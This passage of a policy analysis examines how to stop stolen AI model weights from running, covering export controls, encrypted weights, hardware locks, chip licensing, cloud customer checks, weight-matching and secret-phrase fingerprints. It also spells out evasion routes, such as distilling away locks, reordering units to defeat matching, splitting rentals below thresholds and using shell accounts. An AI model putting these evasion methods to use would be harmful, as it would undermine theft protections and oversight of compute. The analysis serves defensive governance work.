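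The United States could also enforce its controls better. Much of the leakage passed through Southeast Asian companies that bought large quantities of chips with little interference. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. A joint threat from the United States and China would be harder for a third country to ignore, and with China cooperating, smugglers would lose their largest market.

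Some of the difficulty would remain. The Super Micro defendants allegedly acted for the sales revenue, and a shortage of unregistered chips would make selling them more profitable. Either government might also keep a secret cluster, and its own inspectors would not look for it. A state that had stolen a rival's weights would have an obvious reason to keep one.

Export controls also have a less demanding aim than a backstop for stolen weights. They can succeed by keeping China's total computing capacity well below America's, even if hundreds of thousands of chips get through. To stop millions of copies from running, governments would have to find clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which two cooperating governments could probably do. But a hundred copies need only 16 chips, and four years of export controls give no reason to think that any government can reliably find so few, because smugglers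 and small dealers have traded chips in such small quantities all along.

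## Engineering designs for weights that run only on licensed chips

Governments can't reliably find 16 chips held by a thief, so some engineers want the chips to stop a stolen model from running. They have proposed two designs, which people often confuse. In one, the developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to approved chips. This makes theft less likely to succeed, because a thief who copies the file can't use it. In the other, chips need a current licence to work, so a thief without one can't run even an unencrypted copy of the model on them. This could limit the damage after a theft, but only if chips that work without a licence were very hard for a thief to get.

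### How encrypted weights work

Running an encrypted model takes five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate, closely guarded server. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary storage.
2. A chip that needs the model proves what it is, which engineers call attestation. The manufacturer has built a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its firmware (its built-in software) is genuine, then signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running.
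3. The key server checks the signature and compares the statement with the developer's list of approved chips and programs. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The model runs there, and only its answers come out.
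5. To withdraw permission, the developer takes the chip off the list, and the key server sends it no more keys. A chip that already has the key can go on working until it restarts or the key expires, so quick revocation requires short-lived keys.

A thief with only the encrypted file would have to guess which of 2^256 possible keys decrypts it, which is infeasible. To get usable weights, they must break into the key server, corrupt someone who controls the lists of approved chips and programs, or extract the weights from a chip that is running them. The list of programs matters as much as the list of chips, because an approved program that could save the weights to disk would expose them to theft.

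Encryption also has to start before the model is finished. Researchers save unfinished weights many times during training, and any unencrypted copy in storage is worth stealing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model before it leaves them, so that only specified other chips can read it. A developer could then let a foreign customer run the model privately on the customer's own chips, while preventing the customer from copying it or removing its safeguards. During a pause, this would let people in many countries keep using existing models without creating more places where the models could be stolen.

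### What companies have deployed

Some of this technology is already sold as confidential computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the engineering evidence, Ansari (2026) calls Nvidia's H100 the most relevant example because its trusted execution environment is on the AI chip itself. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks its firmware at start-up, and produces attestation reports that a protected part of the server's main processor can verify.

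The main limitation has been model size. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips, which ruled out models too large for one H100, such as DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. It has since released that generation, Blackwell, and advertises that it also protects data on the links between chips. Petrie and colleagues report that Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

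AI companies have published plans for using such hardware. In May 2024 OpenAI called for chips with their own cryptographic identities, so that developers could encrypt weights for particular chips. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, in which a small, verified program handles users' data inside a trusted environment. But a published design does not show how many of a company's servers follow it.

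According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), RAND's 2024 study of weight security proposed 167 measures and also recommended decrypting weights only inside a verified trusted execution environment. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States never enforced, would have required some foreign data centres to keep controlled models behind a narrow interface from 2026, to stop even employees with physical access from taking the weights.

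### One decrypted copy is enough

Encryption protects the weights only until someone gets a decrypted copy, which is an ordinary model file that runs on any suitable hardware. The developer can then change the key, remove the leaking chip from the licensed list and re-encrypt every remaining copy, but none of this affects the stolen copy. Encryption therefore mainly helps prevent usable weights from escaping. It acts as a backstop only when a thief steals the encrypted file from storage.

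Weights are harder to protect when more chips run the model. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that extracting a model "may only require compromising one device". Suppose a developer serves a model on 100,000 chips, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first year and 63% over a ten-year pause. Large models are split across many chips, so a developer could reduce the risk by giving each chip only the key to its own share of the weights.

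Researchers with physical access to trusted hardware have broken it several times. Ansari notes that confidential-computing systems generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they cover, and cites RAND's finding that the H100's protections do not cover such attacks on the GPU itself.

Ansari does not think the protection has to be perfect for most purposes, because even a state with a specialised laboratory could not open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. If the attack leaves traces, inspectors can find them later. This argument is good for enforcing rules on training, since an evader would need many altered chips. It is much weaker for protecting weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once and inspectors who find the damaged chip a month later are too late. A developer is therefore safer running encrypted models in buildings it controls than on chips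 in a rival's hands.

### Weights that work properly only on certain chips

Some researchers have tried to alter the weights so that a copy works badly, or not at all, on unauthorized hardware. Some of these alterations would still protect the weights after a thief had copied them from a chip's memory, which ordinary encryption would not.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested several ways to tie a model to particular hardware. In one, called hard locking, a program measures some physical or numerical quirk of the chip and uses the result as a key to scramble the weights. A small image-recognition model was 95.4% accurate with the right key and 10% accurate with the wrong one, which is no better than guessing among ten categories.

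The strength of the lock depends on which quirk of the chip supplies the key. Counting the clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly gives a key of at most 20 bits. Clifford and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds of processor time per guess with standard encryption, so one processor could try all 2^20 keys in under four days. Scrambling the order of the weights instead raised the time to about a month. A key based on the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when it switches on could have more than 256 bits, too many to guess.

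Chips of the same design also tend to have the same clock count, so a lock based on it could at best keep the weights off other kinds of hardware. It would not stop a thief who bought the approved model of chip. Locks based on the memory pattern can be specific to one chip, but the developer must then prepare a separate copy of the weights for each chip.

The soft locks designed by Clifford and colleagues only make the model worse or slower on the wrong hardware. They trained models to do well with a chosen number format or share of zero weights, and badly with others. A chip without built-in support for the chosen format or share of zeros can imitate it in software, but the model runs more slowly. On OPT-2.7B, an old language model with 2.7 billion parameters, imitation cut the speed of reading a prompt from 4,692 tokens a second to 2,468 in one test, and from 3,505 to 1,865 in another.

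Halving the speed would cut the number of agents a thief could run on 16 H100s from 115 to about 60, by the middle estimate for a model like R1. A thief with suitable data might also remove the lock by training the model further. In some of the image models, five passes through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy, but in others the damage lasted. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their methods provides security on its own.

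*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock for language models that relies on a secret key stored in the chip. In an early layer, the chip must shuffle certain intermediate numbers into a secret order. The developer adjusts the weights to match, so the model gives sensible answers only if the order is right. Large models tolerate small errors, so shuffling numbers at random positions does little harm. Li and colleagues therefore choose the few numbers with unusual influence on the output, then blend them so that a thief can't recover most of the model's ability by getting just a few right.

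They tested the lock on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The wrong key made all four unusable, and a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. They then attacked the lock with full access to the weights and to a working copy's answers. The attacks recovered the positions of at most 86% of 256 protected numbers, and at most 38% of 8,192.

Li and colleagues limited each attack to two hours and ran the experiments on a workstation with one graphics card. A thief with 16 H100s and several months could try much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough computing power might use distillation to replace the whole locked block. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the module they scrambled holds about 134 million weights, or less than 2% of the total, so rebuilding it should take far less computing power than training the model. The lock also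 needs an extra circuit, which no chip already sold contains.

Another method, in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), keeps a small set of important weights inside a trusted execution environment and leaves the rest outside. The paper leaves large language models to future work. The most radical idea in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. The customer's machine would then hold no weight file for a thief to copy, but the developer would need to make new chips for every new model and would still have to guard the original file.

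### How licensed chips work

Chip licensing restricts the hardware rather than the weights file. In a typical scheme, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number along with an allowance of computation or time. The chip checks the signature using a public key in its permanent memory. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Once the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

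The licence has to expire because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, owners control what signals reach their chips and could block an order to switch off. That control doesn't let them fake a renewal that the authority hasn't issued, so the authority can disable a chip by declining to renew its licence.

Ansari describes two ways to build this into a chip. James Petrie has proposed thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each block would need more transistors once engineers add protection against tampering.

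The other is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA. It seals the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, encrypts what leaves, and can block work that breaks its rules. If sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The processor could also disable the chip unless its software is updated about every three months.

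Ansari describes a RAND proposal to cut a chip to 1% of its computing performance when its licence lapses. If the cut affected only arithmetic, it would slow inference by much less than a factor of 100. An H100 serving one R1 user spends about 300 times as long reading weights as doing arithmetic, so it could do the arithmetic 100 times more slowly and still finish before the reading. Even efficient services use only 5% to 10% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, so their output would fall by a factor of five to ten. A licence meant to stop inference should therefore limit memory speed too, or shut the chip down.

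### How would a chip know that the model is stolen?

A licence alone gives a chip no information about the model it runs. Running a stolen model involves the same kind of arithmetic as running a lawful one, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't detect whether someone will use its output to repair a computer system or attack it. The licensing authority therefore has to rely on some other distinction.

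The licensing authority could license only known owners at declared sites. Chips smuggled elsewhere would stop working when their licences came up for renewal, and a thief without a licensed cluster would have nowhere to run the model. Licensing would not stop a registered data-centre owner from running stolen weights alongside lawful work, unless inspectors found out and withheld the next licence.

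Alternatively, the chips could run only approved models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models as safe, along with any required safeguards, and that most chips used for inference might then never need a general licence. This would protect better against theft, because a stolen model that its developer had never released would not be approved and so would not run. A thief could run a stolen copy of an approved model, but only unmodified and with its safeguards in place.

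*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a small-scale version for consumer devices. The manufacturer hides a watermark in the weights of the language model it installs. Before the model runs, a protected part of the device checks for the watermark and blocks the model if the mark is missing or incomplete. The purpose is commercial, to stop people from running other models on the manufacturer's optimised hardware, but a government could use a similar check to enforce a list of approved models.

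A list of forbidden models would work less well than a list of approved ones. Changing a single weight gives the file a different digital fingerprint, and quantisation changes nearly all the weights. The chip would therefore have to recognise a forbidden model even after the thief had altered it, whereas with an approved list it only has to check for an exact match.

Any approved list would also restrict research, since scientists constantly run new and modified models. Petrie and colleagues propose a basic set of rules that would always let chips work in small clusters without a licence, because they argue that bad actors could get that much unrestricted computing anyway. If the exemption matched the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, a thief could still run about a hundred agents. Licensing would then make it harder to run thousands of agents but would not stop a thief with only a small cluster.

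### Covering the chips already sold

The biggest obstacle for licensed chips is the large number of chips without a lock, which by the end of 2026 will probably be equivalent to more than 40 million H100s. A thief will use one of those if possible. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to add controls:

| Method | Works on existing chips? | Main weakness |
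|---|---|---|
| Build the controls into new chips | No | Takes years and needs the chip designer's help |
| Attach extra hardware to finished chips | Yes | Owners may find it easier to disconnect |
| Change the firmware | Yes | Relies on the chip's existing security |
| Change the software on the server's main processor | Yes | Easier to modify or replace than firmware |

A firmware update is the quickest way to add a licence requirement to existing chips. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner can't easily write a substitute, and some can't be returned to an older version after an update. But someone has to install the update. The law could require large cloud companies to do so, while someone with smuggled chips would keep the old firmware.

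Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, then a recall of some chips to add the new hardware. They expect the census to cover a high share of the chips because relatively few multinational companies own most of them. They accept that it would be hard to prove that no government had kept a secret data centre.

They would probably exempt gaming cards, although a malicious person could run inference on a small number of them. They think such a person would be unlikely to have a powerful model's weights if licensed chips had protected the model throughout its development and use. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the exemption then depends on nobody having stolen the weights. Eleven RTX 5090 cards, which cost less than $28,000 at their 2025 price, have just enough memory to hold R1 at 4 bits per weight. The cards would run it more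 slowly than data-centre chips but would not need a licence.

Old chips would gradually matter less if every new chip had a lock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Based on Epoch AI's figures, older chips would stop being useful for developing leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Old chips stay useful for inference much longer than that. A thief with fixed weights doesn't need the newest hardware, and an H100 that is too slow for a leading developer will run R1 as well as before. For stolen weights, the number of unlocked chips that still work matters more than their share of the world's computing power.

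A pause could slow the replacement of old chips further if it capped chip production. Petrie and Aarne note that their estimate would lengthen if the stock of chips grew more slowly. A pause regime could cap production and still replace old chips by allowing new licensed chips mainly in exchange for old ones, which it would then destroy or retrofit.

### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale, from ready to use now to speculative. Some have two ratings because one version is further along than another. These are the ones closest to the two designs, with some simpler controls for comparison:

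| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection, export controls, refusal of service by cloud providers | Ready to use now |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| Proof of what an AI workload did, using trusted execution environments | Needs research and development |
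| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Remote disabling of chips | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Large training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The commercial attestation that encrypted weights rely on is close to ready, but the hardware for licensing chips is not, which is discouraging for a backstop. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Ansari also finds that researchers have paid little attention to hardware controls on inference, since most proposals are for controls on training.

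Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, close to Petrie and Aarne's upper figure. A retrofit might take less time. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

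Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure than the full design and to support only simple rules. They suggest starting with seals, cameras, locks and existing confidential-computing features. These measures would be enough to protect a model in a guarded data centre, where staff would notice somebody opening a server, but would do little to stop a thief with a private cluster.

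Cost is less of an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne aim for controls that add 1% to 2% to the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances. They think developers might accept about 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from political leaders.

### Who would hold the keys

If the weights are encrypted, the developer can hold the key to its own model. That suits a company trying to keep out thieves, but a pause regime might also need to prevent the developer or its government from making an unmonitored copy. Inspectors would then want a say in which chips received the key, and perhaps a system that required both their approval and the developer's to release it.

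Licensed chips raise a harder political problem, because whoever signs the licences can shut down other people's computers. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling for this reason, however good the engineering. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could require signatures from several governments. The number required changes what the system can do:

- If any one government's signature is enough, a state that has stolen a rival's model can license its own secret cluster.
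- If every government must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing.
- If a majority must sign, a group of states can act against the rest. With only the United States and China involved, a majority means both of them.

The basic rules would limit the damage from refusing a licence, because they let small clusters and approved models run without one. A state would be less afraid of a rival's veto if its hospitals and businesses could keep using their existing models. But authorities could not reliably correct mistakes in the basic rules later, since owners could avoid the update.

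A rival state would also need to trust the hardware. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open, so that anyone can check it for hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie warn that reviewers may still miss a deliberate flaw, citing long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that governments could design the security parts together and make each other justify every choice.

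If governments can't cooperate that closely, they could build separate parts. Each device might have two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Two nested enclosures could protect the processors. Each side could then trust the device without trusting the other side's part. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the device's price, which they consider bearable.

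Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if they slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling would therefore protect reasonably well against a large secret cluster but poorly against a spy who needs only one altered device to extract a model.

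Aarne and Petrie describe a risk of shared control, in which a state secretly finds a way around the rules on many devices and then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw. The other states would remain bound by rules that this state could ignore. Any country that could make its own chips could also leave openly by producing unlocked ones, but this would take time and give the others a chance to respond.

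## Customer checks by cloud providers in law and in practice

A thief can run stolen weights on chips rented by the hour from a cloud provider, without buying or smuggling any. But the provider has the customer's payment details, owns the machine and can switch it off, so checks by providers could serve as a backstop without any new hardware. The American rules in force in December 2026, however, apply only to very large rentals by companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. A customer who rents two servers is far below the threshold, and the rules do not cover which model a customer runs.

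### Why providers are a useful control point

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require similar know-your-customer checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Heim and other colleagues widened the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the survey of hardware controls, summarises the four jobs that providers would have: securing what is on their machines, keeping records of who uses how much computing, verifying what customers claim about their work, and cutting off those who break the rules.

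A cloud provider's power to cut off a customer matters most after a theft. The provider can end a rental within minutes, while nobody can shut down an ordinary chip in the thief's possession that quickly. But copying the 671 GB of DeepSeek-R1 over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes only about nine minutes, so a customer who is cut off could be running the model with another provider the same day unless providers warned each other.

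Both proposals were mainly about training. A company that trains a leading model books thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a cloud provider has few such customers and knows them well. Ansari points out that checks on inference would have to handle a very large number of small requests, many of them from programs. Someone who rents 16 chips to run a stolen model looks like any other small customer.

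### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened or kept an account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes a second duty, to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models with potential uses in malicious hacking.

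The identity check applied to accounts of any size, so it would have covered a foreigner who rented a single chip. The reporting duty would not have helped much with stolen weights, because it covered training, and a finished model can be run without further training.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. The last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* is the close of public comments on April 29, 2024, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the legal database AGORA, lists the rule as not enacted. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

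### Renting as a way around export controls

For years, American export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this conclusion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore give a foreign customer remote use of chips that could not be shipped to that customer without a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest route for buyers whom the chip controls are meant to stop.

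The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by extending the 2018 export control law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (FDD Action, 2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, still treated it as a bill in late June, and it does not appear to have become law since.

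Even if it passed, the Act would mainly give BIS clear authority to write rules. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that putting it into practice would require more know-your-customer checks. IAPS, a research institute that favours giving BIS this authority, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Customers could move to a kind of provider that the definition leaves out.

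### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the Act. Its rule of November 19, 2026 regulates the supply of chips to data centres instead of the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China.

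Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is about 758 H100s. A data centre could therefore let Chinese companies use 757 H100s without needing a licence under this provision. At DeepSeek's serving rate, those chips would run about 39,000 copies of R1. In separate groups of 16 chips, at the middle estimate of 115 agents per group, they would run about 5,400 agents.

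The rule has provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't evade the rule by spreading a customer over several linked sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the numbers may still change.

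To comply, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its large customers, a form of know-your-customer check. But this rule gives it no such reason to investigate a French or American company. The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody exports or transfers them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover some foreign use of computers in the United States.

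The most explicit know-your-customer duty in the current chip rules falls on Chinese companies. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of the H200 and similar chips to screen their customers, among other conditions of sale. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires "rigorous" procedures to prevent remote use by unauthorised parties. American officials would struggle to check how well a company in China follows these procedures, and the condition covers who uses the chips but does not mention stolen models.

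### Europe, Britain and China

The best-known European and British AI rules depend on how much compute was used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. British policy uses similar thresholds but is not yet law. Ansari compares both with the revoked American order, which required reports above 10^26 FLOP, and finds that none of the three imposes obligations on inference. The duties also fall on the model's developer, not on the company that rents out the chips.

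China relies more on identity checks. Since 2017 its Cybersecurity Law has required companies to collect users' real names for services such as internet access, domain names and messaging, and Chinese cloud companies commonly ask for identity documents too. These checks make it harder to rent chips anonymously, but a provider that knows who a customer is may still not know which model the customer runs.

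### What a month's rental would trigger

Going by hourly prices, a thief could start with a small rental. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an H800 when it calculated V3's training cost, and large cloud companies often charge more for an H100. The table uses $2 to $4 per chip per hour and a month of 730 hours. The 16 chips are two linked servers of eight.

| | 8 H100s | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
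| Price for one month | $12,000 to $23,000 | $23,000 to $47,000 | $15 million to $29 million |
| Total processing performance | 127,000 | 253,000 | 158 million |
| Compared with the November 2026 threshold | 1% | 2% | 13 times |
| Licence needed for a Chinese customer's use abroad | No | No | Yes |
| Licence needed for a French or American customer's use | No | No | No |
| Identity check for foreigners under the 2024 proposal, had it taken effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

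If 16 chips run about 115 agents, renting them costs $200 to $400 per agent per month, a modest expense for a criminal group. Buying the chips would cost about $500,000, at least ten times the first month's rent.

Applying existing training thresholds to all computing would not catch this customer either. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a month, so they would need about 50 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand would pass it in just under a month.

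A customer who wants 10,000 chips will attract attention for commercial reasons alone, because the provider has to reserve the machines, negotiate a contract and check that the customer can pay up to $29 million a month. A Chinese customer could avoid the licence threshold by renting about 715 chips in each of 14 unlinked data centres, if none of those data centres had other large Chinese customers. But the customer would then need 14 contracts, and any of the providers might ask questions.

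Small customers have easier ways to hide. They can use a shell company, pay someone else to open the account, or break into a legitimate business's account. In the last case, the provider's records identify the victim, who may not notice until the bill arrives. Identity checks still create records that help investigators, but a prepared thief can make those records point to the wrong person.

### Chinese models on American chips

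Present rules do little to constrain which model runs on a chip, as a recent dispute over Chinese AI shows. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes American-owned data centres that rent capacity to inference providers such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which run Chinese models for customers around the world. In November 2026, at least 16 providers with headquarters outside China, including Amazon through its Bedrock service, offered DeepSeek's latest model.

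This is lawful because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Bresnick objects that American chips are helping Chinese developers win users and revenue. The November rule counts only computing provided to Chinese companies, so when an American company rents chips to run a Chinese model, none of that computing counts towards the threshold, however large the service becomes.

A company that loaded a stolen model onto the same chips would look much the same to the data centre's owner. It would be breaking trade secret law, but nobody could enforce that law without first discovering which model the company was running, and the chip rules do not require the owner to find out.

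### Matching the weights file

A provider could look for known stolen files in its customers' storage. The simplest method is to compute a digital fingerprint of each large file and compare it with a list from AI developers, as online services already do to find known illegal images. This catches exact copies but, like a chip's list of forbidden models, misses altered ones.

A more robust test would compare the weights directly. The developer could give the provider a sample of, say, 1,000 weights from secret positions in the file. If the customer's file holds an unrelated model, the correlation between the sample and the weights at the same positions should typically be within about 0.03 of zero. If it holds the stolen model compressed to 4 bits, the correlation would usually stay above 0.9. Light further training would not change the weights enough to hide the match.

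A skilled thief could defeat this test too, by reordering the units inside the model's layers. Many units can be reordered without affecting the model's answers, as long as the weights into and out of each unit move with it. The secret positions would then hold different numbers. The provider would need a comparison that does not depend on order, and perhaps the complete original weights, which would give thieves another copy to steal.

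The provider must also be able to read the file, and often it can't. A customer can upload an encrypted file and decrypt it only in the memory of the rented machine. If the machine has a trusted execution environment, even the provider that owns it can't read that memory. The technology that protects a developer's weights in someone else's data centre would protect a stolen copy just as well. Providers could refuse to rent large clusters of such machines to customers they had not vetted, though this would also inconvenience hospitals and banks that have good reasons for secrecy.

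### Testing a service with a secret phrase

If the thief sells access to the stolen model, the developer can test it from outside, without access to the weights or the provider's cooperation. Before the theft, the developer trains the model to respond to a secret phrase with an odd answer, such as a string of ten random tokens. Another model would almost never produce that string by chance, so anyone who knows the phrase can send it to a suspicious service and look for the answer.

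A match does not by itself prove theft, because the suspicious service might be passing its customers' requests to the developer's own servers. The developer can rule this out by checking whether the phrase reached its servers at the same moment. It should also keep many phrases in reserve, because each test reveals one to the service's operator, who can block it or train another model to give the same answer and confuse later tests.

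Further training may also erase the secret response. A student model distilled from the stolen one might never learn it, since the thief is unlikely to include the phrase in the training questions. The larger problem is that outsiders can't test a model the thief keeps private. A group using a hundred agents to write malicious software, for example, doesn't need to give strangers access to them. The method is therefore best suited to catching commercial pirates and governments that put a stolen model into a public product.

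### Verifying which model a data centre runs

A provider that runs the model for its customers knows which model it has loaded, but proving this to someone else is difficult. One method is to record a random sample of requests and answers, then have inspectors run the same requests through the model the provider declared, on a computer they trust. Small numerical differences between chips can change a few tokens, so the inspectors would check whether each recorded token was a likely choice for the declared model. With a large enough sample, this check would reveal answers from a different model.

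This proves that the sampled answers came from the declared model, but inspectors would also have to account for all the chips' time to show that the data centre did nothing else. If a site with 1,000 H100s did declared work that needed only 900 of them, the other 100 could run about 5,000 copies of R1 at DeepSeek's rate. Output per chip varies so much between set-ups that inspectors could easily mistake a hidden workload of this size for inefficiency.

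Attestation could avoid some of that guesswork, because the chip would sign a statement about the software and model it had loaded. According to Ansari, Google sells machines with this feature, but none of the four large AI services in the study offers it to customers who buy access to a model. Ansari expects adding it to take two to three years and sees business decisions as a bigger obstacle than missing technology. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given answer are roughly five to ten years away.

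Sampling users' requests also exposes what they ask. Ansari notes that privacy is a harder problem for inference than for training, because records of individual requests can reveal a user's health, business plans or politics. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by running the comparison on a sealed machine that reported only whether the answers matched, but they would then have to trust that machine.

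### Resellers and small providers abroad

The company that owns the chips often doesn't know who uses them. A data centre may rent a thousand chips to an inference provider, which sells access to software companies, which serve the public. Each company can check only its own customers. The American proposal of 2024 would have extended its duties to foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not to foreign providers without an American partner.

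The large providers are the easiest to bring into a customer-check scheme. Bresnick reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than half of the cloud market, so an agreement among three companies could cover most rentals. A thief who needs 16 chips can still rent them from any other provider, including a small firm with a few racks in a country that has no customer-check law, but far fewer providers can supply 10,000.

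Sometimes the cloud provider is the suspect, and a customer check is of little use if the company responsible for it wants to keep the customer secret. According to Bresnick, the November rule was largely a response to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing Nvidia chips.

Export licences for chips give governments some influence over cloud providers abroad, because officials can make customer checks a condition of each sale, as they did for the H200. This influence shrinks when sales no longer need a licence. In July 2026 BIS announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips in the country without one. The wider agreement between the United States and the UAE may still include conditions, but American officials no longer review each of these shipments.

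### How ready are controls on inference?

Ansari's September 2026 study is the broadest evidence on what providers can already do. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Ansari included only mechanisms supported by at least two sources, then looked for each one in the documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, Google's Vertex AI and, more briefly, Amazon's Bedrock. Where sources disagreed about how ready a mechanism was, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

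Fifteen of the 20 already have a commercial foundation, meaning that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in a product.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Counts of tokens per request; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; region that served a request; account identity and request logs | Signed records of agents' use of tools; reports of capability tests; records of sources used; readable reasoning | Access control for each customer; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolation of agents' tools; off-switch |
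| About 2 to 3 years | Logs of which experts a model uses | Attestation from a trusted execution environment | |
| About 5 to 10 years | | Cryptographic proofs of inference; a hardware certificate for each answer | |
| Speculative | Power and cost of each request | | |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted agreement score was 0.74, which researchers usually call substantial, but Ansari warns that seven cases are too few to rely on the exact figure. The unweighted score was 0.53.

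Ansari's "in commercial use" rating also means only that the technology exists, and a regulator might need a much stronger version. For example, providers can record which region handled a request, but this record shows where the request entered the system, not which physical chip did the work. Similarly, account identity lets a provider connect requests to a customer's account, but the provider may not have checked the customer as thoroughly as a bank would.

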